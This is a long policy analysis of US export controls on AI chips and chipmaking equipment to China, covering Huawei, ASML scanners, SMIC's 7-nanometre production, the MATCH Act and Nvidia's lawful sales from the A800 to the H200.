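Critics of the controls often say that the US turned Huawei from a good customer into a dangerous competitor, and there is some evidence for this. CSIS found that after the US measures against Huawei and another Chinese telecoms company, ZTE, Beijing began to treat self-sufficiency in chips as a matter of national security as well as industrial policy. Huawei, which used to design chips and have TSMC make them, has since moved into chip factories, memory and chipmaking tools.

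Huawei has also gained customers. Nvidia had about 90% of the Chinese AI chip market before the controls, and by May 2025 Huang put its share at 50%. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) forecast that the two Chinese companies would dominate the country's AI servers as Nvidia retreated. US rules caused much of that retreat, though pressure from Beijing to buy Chinese chips added to it.

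Huawei's chips have fallen behind Nvidia's since the company's listing in 2019. The Ascend 910 of that year, which Huawei designed before the cut-off, had a peak 16-bit speed of 256 trillion operations per second, according to the table in Blablová and Rahman. Nvidia's best chip at the time, the V100, had a peak of 125 trillion. Peak speeds overstate the performance of chips with poor software, so the Ascend's lead was probably smaller in practice. By 2025, Huawei's 910C had a third of the speed of Nvidia's B200, and in 2026 the 950 has about a seventh of the 4-bit speed of Nvidia's B300. Blablová and Rahman describe Chinese hardware as catching up, but they measure from 2017, when China had almost nothing to compare.

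Huawei's dependence on foreign parts further weakens the critics' case. The Ascend chips that made the controls look like a failure in 2024 and 2025 contained Korean memory, and many also contained Taiwanese dies, so they were not evidence of Chinese self-sufficiency.

That argument will not hold indefinitely, however. In Epoch AI's breakdown for 2026, about 990,000 of the 1.5 million Ascend chips use memory that probably comes from Chinese firms, and SMIC makes most of the year's dies, although on foreign machines. Huawei could hardly have made these chips two years earlier, though they are mediocre and its total output for the year works out to less than 4% of Nvidia's.

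The controls' effect on Huawei should be judged against a Huawei that had kept access to TSMC. That company would have had less reason to pay for Chinese factories, and more Chinese companies might have stayed with Nvidia. But it would have had the same engineers, 3-nanometre dies and as much Korean memory as it could afford. Judging by Huawei's chips from 2018 and 2019, it would probably have been a more serious rival to Nvidia than Huawei is now.

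## Lithography machines: EUV refused, older Dutch and Japanese tools sold

SMIC, the foundry that now makes most of Huawei's AI dies, prints them on Dutch machines, most of which it bought legally. None are EUV machines, because the Dutch government has blocked ASML from shipping them to China since 2019. But China has several hundred of the older immersion DUV machines, and ASML's engineers still service them.

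### Why the wavelength matters

A lithography machine, or scanner, shines light through a patterned mask and projects a shrunken image of the circuit onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Engineers describe how fine an image it can print by the half-pitch, which is half the distance from one line to the next. The smallest possible half-pitch is:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

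The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. Chipmakers raise it to 1.35 by putting water between the lens and the wafer, a technique called immersion. The factor k1 covers everything else, such as the mask, the coating and the angle of the light. Skilled engineers can lower k1, but not below 0.25 for a single exposure, and the practical limit is about 0.28.

With a k1 of 0.28, an immersion DUV machine has a half-pitch of 0.28 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or 40 nanometres. For EUV, the same k1 gives 0.28 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33, or 11.5 nanometres. Factories usually run EUV with a higher k1 and get 13 to 16 nanometres, which is still about a third of the immersion figure.

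No part of a 7-nanometre chip has to measure 7 nanometres. In TSMC's first 7-nanometre process, the densest wiring repeats every 40 nanometres, a half-pitch of 20. Printing this wiring in one immersion exposure would require a k1 of 0.14, which is impossible. With EUV, the required k1 is 0.49, which is easily achievable.

Chipmakers without EUV therefore use multiple patterning. In the simplest version, they put the odd-numbered lines on one mask and the even-numbered lines on another, print each set at a spacing of 80 nanometres, and interleave them. In another version, they print coarse lines, coat the sides with a thin film and remove the original lines, leaving two strips of film for each line. Repeating the process yields four strips per line. This method produces only long parallel lines, so further exposures have to cut them into pieces, and a single layer can take three or four exposures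 in all.

TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips this way in 2018, so SMIC was repeating a known method. The next generation, 5-nanometre, is harder because its densest wiring repeats about every 30 nanometres. Doubling the number of lines in an 80-nanometre pattern only reduces the spacing to 40 nanometres, so the chipmaker has to quadruple them.

Making 7-nanometre chips without EUV takes more time and machinery. ASML estimated in the mid-2010s that such a chip would need 34 critical exposures with immersion machines and 9 with EUV. Each extra exposure also means more coating, etching and measuring. ASML had a commercial interest in promoting EUV, but nobody disputes that immersion machines need more exposures.

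The extra exposures also lower yield, the share of dies that work. Each exposure must line up with the last to within a few nanometres, and the misalignment is called overlay error. If each of the 25 extra exposures spoiled 1% of the dies, about 22% would be lost in total.

### How the rules reached the older machines

The refusal of EUV came before nearly all other equipment controls. In July 2019, two months after the Huawei listing, the US government persuaded the Dutch to cancel the licence for an EUV machine that ASML was to send SMIC, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, which relies here on Reuters reporting.

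When BIS put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, the strictest terms covered only items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres and below. Few tools met that condition, because most of the equipment in a 7-nanometre factory can also make older chips.

The American rules of October 2022 were much broader. They stopped US toolmakers from supplying any Chinese factory that made advanced logic or memory chips, and stopped American citizens from helping such a factory. Dutch and Japanese companies could continue to supply these factories. Japan's controls took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch ones in September 2023.

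The Dutch rule used overlay to separate advanced scanners from ordinary ones. As a result, it did not cover ASML's NXT:1980i, which was good enough for 7-nanometre work, and closing that gap took another year.

| ASML machine | Overlay error | Rule for sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| EUV | — | No licences since 2019 |
| Immersion, NXT:2000i and newer | 1.5 nanometres or less | Dutch licence since September 2023 |
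| Immersion, NXT:1970i and 1980i | Above 1.5 and up to 2.4 nanometres | US licence for advanced factories under the October 2023 rules, then Dutch licence from September 2024 |
| DUV without water | Larger | No licence for ordinary factories |

A Chinese factory that makes older kinds of chips can still get an immersion machine if the Dutch government grants a licence. Neither the Dutch nor the Japanese rules stop companies from servicing machines they have already sold, which ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes as a major gap. The American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA may not service equipment in China's advanced factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still do, including in factories known to make advanced chips.

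### The Korean and Taiwanese factories in China

Some of the most advanced chip factories in China belong to foreign companies. Samsung makes more than a third of its flash memory in Xi'an, SK Hynix makes around 40% of its DRAM in Wuxi, and TSMC has a factory in Nanjing. The October 2022 rules would have cut these factories off from American tools, so BIS exempted them for a year. It made the exemption open-ended for Samsung and SK Hynix in 2023 and for TSMC in 2024.

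In August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw the open-ended exemptions at the end of the year. It then replaced them with annual licences for 2026, which let the factories keep running but require their owners to reapply each year.

This exemption for allies seems reasonable. Closing the factories would have hurt two of the governments whose cooperation Washington needed and reduced the world's supply of memory. Tools or know-how could pass from these factories to Chinese ones, but so far Chinese chipmakers have obtained more equipment by buying it directly and legally.

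### What China bought

ASML's sales to China were €2.9 billion in 2022, €7.3 billion in 2023 and €10.2 billion in 2024. The largest American toolmakers saw a similar jump. The shares below come from the companies' annual reports, except ASML's for 2025, which is from AlgeriaTech's *Beyond EUV*. The American companies' financial years end in June or October.

| China's share of revenue | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
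|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | 14% | 26% | 36% | 33% |
| Applied Materials | 28% | 27% | 37% | 30% |
| Lam Research | 31% | 26% | 42% | 34% |
| KLA | 29% | 27% | 43% | 33% |

At Tokyo Electron, China's share rose from about a quarter in the year to March 2023 to 44% in the following year.

In October 2025 the House Select Committee on China reported that Chinese buyers had spent $38 billion with these five companies in 2024, 66% more than in 2022 and about 39% of their total sales. The committee treated this as a failure of the controls and asked for bans that would cover all of China and extend to components.

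China's spending on foreign equipment rose fastest in the two years after the toughest rules came out, partly because Chinese chipmakers expected the rules to get tougher still. The CSIS study reports that the heads of ASML and ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, told investors in July 2024 that Chinese customers would soon buy less because they were struggling to "digest" what they had. Many machines had probably not yet been installed. A Lam executive described the same pattern a month later. BIS encouraged stockpiling on this huge scale by updating its rules about once a year, so buyers knew roughly when to expect the next round.

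CSIS argues that the controls changed the mix of demand more than the amount, with China buying fewer advanced tools and more tools for older chips, while the advanced tools went to Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and elsewhere. This is probably right for EUV but less clear for etching and deposition tools. Many of those work equally well in old and new production lines, and CSIS says Chinese companies are probably trying to use uncontrolled tools to make advanced chips.

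The CSIS study also helps explain why direct exports of chipmaking equipment from the United States to China fell by more than a third between 2021 and 2024. American toolmakers increasingly ship from factories in places like Singapore and Malaysia. CSIS found that their equipment sales in China were 1.6 times direct US exports in 2021 and 3.1 times in 2024. Multiplying these ratios by the Congressional Research Service's export figures gives sales of about $11 billion in 2021 and $13 billion in 2024, so total sales apparently grew. CSIS's industry sources said that much of the move abroad was originally a legal way to avoid controls that applied only to goods leaving the United States.

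Illegal sales look small by comparison. In February 2026 BIS announced that Applied Materials would pay about $252 million for sending SMIC ion implanters, machines that fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. Applied had sent the equipment from the United States to its South Korean subsidiary, which shipped it to China in 2021 and 2022 without the licence that SMIC's listing required. The penalty was the legal maximum, about twice the value of the goods.

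The implanters that reached China despite the controls were worth roughly $126 million, while Applied's ordinary sales to China exceeded $7 billion a year at the time. BIS may have missed other cases, but it would have to have missed a great many for enforcement failures to matter as much as the limited scope of the rules.

### What SMIC does with the machines

SMIC's 7-nanometre-class processes, N+1 and N+2, use ASML's DUV machines and multiple patterning, according to Wccftech's *China's Chip Industry Depends on One Key Piece of Equipment from ASML*. Since late 2025, a Huawei phone has used the Kirin 9030, a processor made with the newer N+3 process. The reverse-engineering firm TechInsights examined the processor that December and concluded that N+3 was a real step beyond N+2 but substantially less dense than TSMC's and Samsung's 5-nanometre processes. It also concluded that yields were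 likely to be a serious problem. N+3 can fairly be called "5-nanometre-class" only in a loose sense.

SMIC doesn't publish its yields. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that close to 40% of Huawei's AI dies worked, up from about 20% a year earlier, and that Huawei was aiming for 60%. The low figure is partly due to the size of the dies. In the simplest model, defects land on the wafer at random, and the share of dies without a defect is:

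yield = e^(−die area × defects per unit of area)

If there are 0.14 defects per square centimetre, the yield is 40% for a die of 665 square millimetres, the size of those in the Ascend 910C, and 58% for a die of 400 square millimetres, about the size of those in the 950 chips. A wafer fits about 80 of the large dies or 143 of the small ones, so it produces 32 good large dies or 82 good small ones. The small dies therefore provide about 55% more working silicon by area. The model is crude, since Huawei can sell a die with a few faulty parts switched off, but it shows why a foundry with SMIC's problems would want smaller dies.

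In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC planned to double its 7-nanometre capacity in 2026. Patel and colleagues thought SMIC could make enough dies that year for 5 million 910C chips. At two dies per chip and 32 good dies per wafer, that would take about 26,000 wafers a month.

That would need about nine NXT:1980 scanners, if they average half their top speed. With 34 critical exposures for each wafer, the total is about 885,000 exposures a month. An NXT:1980 can expose up to 275 wafers an hour, so at half that rate it makes about 100,000 exposures a month. A real factory needs more machines, to handle less critical layers and to cover for breakdowns, and SMIC makes other advanced chips too. But even three or four times as many would be a small part of the fleet China already has. A ban on selling new immersion machines would therefore do little to limit Huawei's output of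 AI dies for some time. It would do more to hold back a large expansion, especially in memory, where CXMT and the flash-memory maker YMTC also depend on these machines.

Even by a demanding standard, the controls have stopped Chinese factories from using EUV machines in production, since China would almost certainly have had the machines by about 2020 without the Dutch refusal. The controls delayed China's 7-nanometre chips and made them expensive and wasteful to produce, but did not stop them.

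### Chinese scanners

China wanted its own scanners before 2019. A 2015 government roadmap, quoted by CSIS, called for domestic immersion DUV machines before 2025 and domestic EUV machines before 2030. By 2023, Chinese companies supplied between a tenth and a seventh of the chipmaking equipment bought in China, depending on the estimate. They are strongest in etching and deposition, where ChinaTalk puts them at or near the level that advanced chips require, and weakest in lithography.

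In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing an immersion machine from a Shanghai startup, Yuliangsheng. The machine was designed for 28-nanometre chips, and SMIC hoped to reach 7 nanometres with multiple patterning. Such a test can show that a machine prints good patterns, but it takes much longer to find out whether the machine can print them on thousands of wafers a day for months while keeping the overlay error tiny.

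China's EUV effort is further from production. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had finished a prototype early that year. It filled most of a factory floor and could generate EUV light, but had not produced a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips in 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, and chips made with its machines went on sale in 2019. The Chinese team should need less than 18 years, because it knows the design works and has people who have done it before. But besides generating the light, ASML also needed extremely smooth mirrors from the German company Zeiss, and it spent years improving the machines before they ran reliably.

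*Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), by a pseudonymous engineer with 30 years in the field, rejects forecasts that China will make advanced immersion scanners by 2030. The engineer says that Nikon's immersion machines are as good as ASML's, but that even Nikon can't get them into advanced factories. The engineer argues that a rival needs customers who will run its machines in production and help improve them, and that customers who have ASML's machines see no reason to do that.

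This explains well why ASML has so little competition in Taiwan or South Korea, but it applies less well to China, where SMIC may have to accept a worse machine because it can't buy a better one or because Beijing tells it to.

### The MATCH Act

Congress is now trying to close the gap between American and allied rules through the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), short for Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware. As introduced, the bill required the administration to start negotiating with the allies immediately and gave them 150 days to adopt matching controls. If they did not, the US government would have to impose the controls itself, by claiming jurisdiction over the allies' machines or restricting the American components inside them. The administration could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days.

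The original text had two main parts. The first would have barred all buyers in China, except existing foreign-owned factories such as Samsung's, from obtaining certain types of equipment. These included all immersion DUV machines "regardless of overlay", which would have removed the distinctions in the Dutch rules. The second part would have applied to every chip factory run by CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC, YMTC, or their subsidiaries and affiliates, according to *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Rep. Baumgartner's office. The US would have refused licences to sell to these factories or to service their equipment. The text defined servicing to include remote diagnosis, software updates, training and advice.

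The bill as introduced would have expired after five years, although ChinaTalk describes it as nearly permanent because no president could reverse it alone. It would still have been harder to give up in negotiations than a BIS rule like the suspended affiliates rule.

The sponsors introduced the bill in the House on April 2, 2026, and its scope narrowed almost immediately. Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* attributes the cuts to objections from allies and American technology companies. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that an amendment dropped the blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools, which cut deep, narrow holes for memory chips at very low temperatures. The ban on immersion machines remained. By June, an amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) required a licence for servicing but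 omitted the original text's blanket policy of denying such licences.

In July the bill's supporters attached it to the annual defence bill, along with one measure on AI chip sales and another on tracking chips. Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On December 3 the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to the three measures. Under the negotiated version, companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools in China, according to Faisal (2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

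On December 8, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported Senator Ruben Gallego's warning that the MATCH Act was too broad and might have to wait until the new year. The text of the defence bill, released the same day, included the Act. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote within days. It quoted Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, as saying that the Act was softer than the original but would still require a ban on using US technology in exports of several critical tools that China can buy today. The Dutch and Japanese rules stay as they are until both houses pass the defence bill and the president signs it.

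### What the allies would lose

The Dutch government objects to the MATCH Act on principle as well as over its cost. It told Politico that the Act's reach over ASML was unacceptable between partners, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Dutch trade minister planned to spend December 9 and 10 in Washington arguing against it. The EU's trade commissioner has said that allies should agree on export controls through consultation. *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) reports a senior European official's complaint that the White House just says the bill is Congress's idea. Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon would face the same pressure.

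Estimates of the cost to ASML vary with what each bank assumed:

- JPMorgan expects revenue to be 10% lower than projected and earnings per share about 12% lower, according to Pascoe (2026), in *JP Morgan analysts say US law will cut ASML revenue by 10%*. In its worst case, ASML also loses up to half of its revenue from servicing immersion machines.
- Bank of America looked at a full ban on immersion machines and related services, and put the loss at 14% to 15% of revenue, before any offsetting gains.
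- IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) put up to $9 billion of sales at risk.

The second estimate leaves out offsetting gains, which could be substantial. If Chinese factories make fewer chips, factories elsewhere may make more, and will need scanners to do it. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, made this argument to investors in July 2024, saying that ASML models the world's demand for wafers and doesn't care which country makes them. In October 2026, with the MATCH Act in Congress, he warned that the Act would speed up China's development of competing technology (Zhang 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). The two statements aren't strictly contradictory, since the first is about total demand and the second about future rivals. But if the first is right, ASML should eventually recover much of the revenue it loses on machine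 sales. Servicing revenue is harder to replace, because selling machines elsewhere doesn't bring back service work on those already in China.

### Would the machines stop?

@lithos_graphein estimates that China has about 350 immersion scanners, worth more than $25 billion, or some $70 million each. Unlike stockpiled memory chips, scanners need continuing support from their makers. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at their customers' factories to calibrate machines, swap parts and find faults. Some experts told ChinaTalk that without this help the restricted tools would all stop working within a year.

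ChinaTalk doubts that the factories would halt. The field engineers are mostly Chinese, hired in China, and often work for subcontractors. If ASML left, SMIC could employ the same people at higher salaries. Parts would be a bigger problem. A DUV scanner's laser wears out, for instance, and the replacement usually comes from Cymer, which ASML owns, or from Gigaphoton of Japan. It's unclear whether the Act would stop those companies from supplying lasers for a machine that ASML may not service. Beijing RSLaser might provide a substitute, and unauthorised parts are common in the industry. Tokyo Electron's etching and deposition tools have Chinese replacements, though these may be slower and too few at first. There is no Chinese replacement for ASML's scanners, and ChinaTalk thinks that losing them could end advanced chipmaking in China for some years.

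American toolmakers had to stop supporting China's advanced factories in October 2022, and SMIC's output of 7-nanometre chips has grown since then. This partial precedent counts against predictions of a quick collapse, but SMIC still had ASML's engineers, and scanners are the hardest machines in the factory to keep running without their maker. A gradual decline seems more likely than a sudden stop, with yields falling first. SMIC could take some machines apart to repair others, and its fleet is large enough that it could do so for quite a while.

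@lithos_graphein considers the decline less important than the opening it would give a Chinese toolmaker. Once ASML left, such a company (Shanghai Aishengna, in the essay) could service the whole fleet and copy it part by part. It would also gain access to the data that the scanners generate about themselves, which even the factories that own them can't see. ASML uses that data to improve its machines, and the engineer believes a Chinese company with the same data could build the banned scanners itself. The engineer recommends continuing to sell China some immersion machines so that no local rival gets that chance, arguing that SMIC's chips will become obsolete anyway.

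The point about data is the strongest part of this case, though outsiders can't easily check it. The point about copying is weaker. Chinese companies have owned these machines for years and could have taken one apart at any time, though they would have lost the scanner and ASML's goodwill. Knowing what a part looks like also isn't enough to know how to make it, as the essay's own account of China's two decades of failures suggests. And if time favors Washington, as the engineer says, it's hard to see why access to some old machines would undo that advantage so completely.

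The softer wording on servicing matters more here than the ban on sales. If the Act requires a licence and BIS refuses every application, ASML's engineers will leave, and the result will show which side was right about the 350 machines. But BIS could also let the engineers keep working at factories that make older chips while barring them from SMIC's advanced lines. That would restrict servicing of the machines that print AI dies without leaving the rest to a Chinese competitor. It would depend on inspectors being able to tell which machines were making advanced chips, in factories where the same scanner can make both advanced and older ones.

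## Nvidia's lawful sales to China, from the A800 to the H200

Huawei and SMIC have supplied only part of China's AI chips. Between 2020 and early 2025, Nvidia sold Chinese companies about 1.9 million data-centre processors legally under US rules. Most were designed to fall just below the export threshold in force at the time. How much computing power China got from these sales depended on where BIS set the threshold and, from 2025, on whether Beijing let Chinese companies buy the chips.

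### The 2022 threshold and the slower links

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if its processing speed was at least 4,800, on the measure that BIS later named TPP, and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, had a processing speed of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600, so BIS had evidently set both thresholds to cover it. The newer H100 easily exceeded both.

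The rule restricted only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia cut the link speed on its A100 and H100 to 400 gigabytes per second without slowing their AI calculations. It sold the modified versions as the A800 and H800, respectively.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB per second) | Memory | Memory speed (TB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 80 GB | 2.0 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 80 GB | 2.0 |
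| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 80 GB | 3.35 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 80 GB | 3.35 |
| H20 | 2,370 | 900 | 96 GB | 4.0 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 141 GB | 4.8 |

BIS tested link speed because training a large model takes thousands of chips that must keep combining their results, so slow links can leave expensive processors waiting. But training slows by less than the links do. Suppose the eight chips in a server each hold 10 gigabytes of results to add together. With the usual method, each chip sends about 17.5 gigabytes. Nvidia's quoted link speeds count traffic in both directions, so an H100 can send 450 gigabytes per second and finishes in 0.04 seconds, while an H800 can send 200 and takes 0.09 seconds. If the chips do a second of arithmetic between exchanges, the H800 server is about 5% slower overall.

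Some ways of dividing a model among chips require far more frequent data exchanges, so the restricted links would slow them more. But engineers can avoid many of these methods, and can often exchange data while the chips compute. The restricted links also connect only the chips inside one server. Data travels between servers through network cards at about 50 gigabytes per second each way, and an H800 could use the same cards as an H100. The slowest connection in a large training cluster was therefore the same for Chinese and American buyers. DeepSeek trained its best-known early models on H800s.

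BIS took a year to close the gap. A rule requiring a licence for any chip with either high speed or fast links would have covered both chips from the start.

### The 2023 threshold and the H20

In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed condition and tested arithmetic in two ways. It kept TPP and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the die in square millimetres. With a limit on TPP alone, a company could sell small, efficient chips that each stayed under it, and buyers could connect as many as they needed. For chips designed or marketed for data centres, the rules for China worked like this:

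| TPP | Performance density | What the exporter needs |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | A licence |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | A licence |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS, which can demand a licence |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS, which can demand a licence |
| Other combinations | | Neither |

The A800 and H800 both fell in the top row. Nvidia's replacement, the H20, used the same die as the H100, about 814 square millimetres, with most of its arithmetic capacity disabled. At peak it performs 296 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 296 × 8, or 2,368, and its performance density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or 2.9. That puts it in the bottom row, just under the TPP threshold of 2,400 and a little under the density threshold of 3.2.

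The rule did not limit memory, and it no longer limited the speed of links between chips. Nvidia gave the H20 more and faster memory than the H100 and restored the full link speed of 900 gigabytes per second.

The effect on an AI model's speed depends on the task. A model with 70 billion parameters stored as 8-bit numbers fills 70 gigabytes. To write each token (a word or part of a word) for a single user, the chip has to read all 70 gigabytes from memory, which takes 17.5 milliseconds on an H20 and 21 milliseconds on an H100. The arithmetic, two operations per parameter, takes less than half a millisecond on either chip, so the H20 writes about a fifth faster.

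When a chip reads a question, it can process all the tokens together, unlike when it writes an answer. A question of 2,000 tokens takes 280 trillion operations, or about 0.95 seconds on an H20 and 0.14 on an H100. Serving many users at once also favours the H100, since one pass through memory can then produce a token for each of them. In this example, the H100 would overtake the H20 at around 44 simultaneous users. But each conversation needs its own memory, and after loading the model the H20 has 26 gigabytes left for conversations, compared with 10 on the H100. Long conversations therefore reduce the H100's advantage.

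Training speed usually depends on arithmetic, so a buyer would need between six and seven H20s to match one H100 for training. The 2023 rule thus allowed China to buy chips that were good at running models but not chips that were good at training them. This division has become less clear as developers train models by having them generate millions of attempts at a problem and rewarding the successful ones. The H20 is good at generating those attempts.

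### How many chips China bought

The most detailed count of lawful purchases is in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which relies largely on Epoch AI's data. It covers sales of Nvidia and rival AMD chips before any H200s arrived.

| Chip | When on sale to China | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| AMD MI250X | Before October 2022 | 3,000 | 600 |
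| Nvidia A800 | Late 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | Late 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | After October 2023, until April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI308X | After October 2023 | 32,500 | 21,500 |

The total is about 460,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence range of 395,000 to 570,000. Most of the uncertainty comes from the A100 figure, because Nvidia sold that chip worldwide and analysts have to guess China's share. The later models went only to China, which makes them easier to trace in Nvidia's accounts.

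The MI308X figure looks too high because it implies that each chip has two thirds of an H100's speed, or a TPP of about 10,500, more than twice the level at which the 2023 rule required a licence. A chip below that level would count for at most 0.3 of an H100. The correction would reduce the total by only about 12,000.

The H800 made up 6% of the chips that China bought lawfully up to 2025 and a quarter of their computing power. In the year that BIS took to fix the link-speed test, the H800 and A800 together supplied a third of that computing power.

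The H20 is harder to judge because the result depends on whether chips are compared by arithmetic or memory speed. The 1.5 million H20s equal 224,000 H100s in arithmetic but about 1.8 million in memory speed. At typical 2024 prices of about $13,000 for an H20 and $28,000 for an H100, Chinese buyers could have bought some 700,000 H100s for the same money, if Nvidia had had that many to sell. By this rough comparison, the 2023 rule left them with about a third of the arithmetic they would otherwise have had, which seriously restricted training. It also gave them about two and a half times the memory speed, which was close to a subsidy for running models.

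### The H20 ban, the 15% deal and Beijing's response

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it now needed a licence to export the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory speed or link speed. The letter addressed the weakness in the 2023 thresholds eighteen months after they were set, when Nvidia had already sold China well over a million chips under them. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use.

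The government reversed the policy three months later, as Becher describes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August it agreed to issue licences to Nvidia and AMD in return for 15% of the proceeds. This was legally awkward because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control statute forbids charging a fee for a licence application. The arrangement also made it harder to present the licence as a judgment about security, since the payment did nothing to reduce any risk the chips posed.

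The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, defended the sales in July by saying that the United States wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology and was not selling them even its third-best chips. Chinese officials were already uneasy about relying on Nvidia, and according to the Financial Times some found the remarks insulting. At the end of July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, including ways to track the chip or shut it down remotely. Nvidia denied building in any such features. Officials then urged companies to avoid the H20, and in September told the largest ones to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another card Nvidia had designed for China.

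Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s from August to October 2025, roughly 1% of what it had sold in the quarter of the ban. American rules can explain little of that collapse, apart from some delay in issuing licences, because the US was now willing to license the chip. Beijing, which had mostly complained about American restrictions on chips, began imposing its own in the summer of 2025.

### A threshold drawn around the H200

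On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more and faster memory, so it has none of the weaknesses that Nvidia had built into its earlier chips for China. Its TPP is 6.7 times the H20's.

BIS put the decision into effect in January 2026. The new policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000, according to JD Supra, and memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS set these limits to fit the chips in Trump's announcement, which included AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory speed of 6,000 gigabytes per second. In 2022 and 2023, by contrast, Nvidia had designed chips to fit BIS's limits.

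Besides limiting sales to half of the maker's American volume, the rule requires the exporter to show that:

- the United States has enough of the chip, and production for China will not divert foundry capacity from chips for American customers;
- an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the product's performance and security;
- the Chinese buyer screens its own customers and has safeguards on remote access.

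The last two conditions appear in Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Some of the conditions are harder to verify than others. A laboratory can check a chip's speed in an afternoon, but it is hard to check whether a wafer used for an H200 would otherwise have become a chip for an American customer, because Nvidia and TSMC plan production many months ahead and keep those plans private. Once a chip is running in a Chinese data centre, BIS also has to rely largely on the buyer to report who is using it.

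The easier review applies only to exports from the United States. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that shipments from other countries still face a presumption of denial. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to pass through the United States on their way to China. The US government collects a 25% tariff when they enter, as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains. Taxing imports avoids the constitutional objection to the earlier 15% deal, although the effect on Nvidia is much the same.

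### 879,000 approvals

For most of 2026, the public knew only that BIS had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy chips. On November 19, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licensing records, which the government normally keeps confidential. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that exporters asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China and that BIS approved more than 879,000. It adds that some of Nvidia's applications relied on intermediaries that might be fronts for smuggling.

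The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026. According to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), they included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. Together these companies account for 31% of the approved chips. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, which is separate from the Entity List and doesn't by itself prevent them from buying chips. McGuire, the former official, called their share astonishing and doubted that the Commerce Department had done a serious security review. However, he described the chips as already shipped, while the records show only approvals.

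Other evidence suggests that the review was hurried. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to approve sales faster. The Commerce Department replied to the committee that the January rule imposes significant extra security requirements on applicants.

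If Nvidia and AMD had delivered all 879,000, China would have received almost twice as much computing power as it lawfully bought from 2020 to 2025. But in July 2026 Kessler told the House committee that there had been "very few shipments" to the mainland or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

### Beijing's quota

The delay was mostly on the Chinese side. Each purchase needed approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, which gave none for months. When the January rule came out, Roy (2026) noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that even David Sacks, the White House adviser who had backed the sales, had said China was rejecting the H200.

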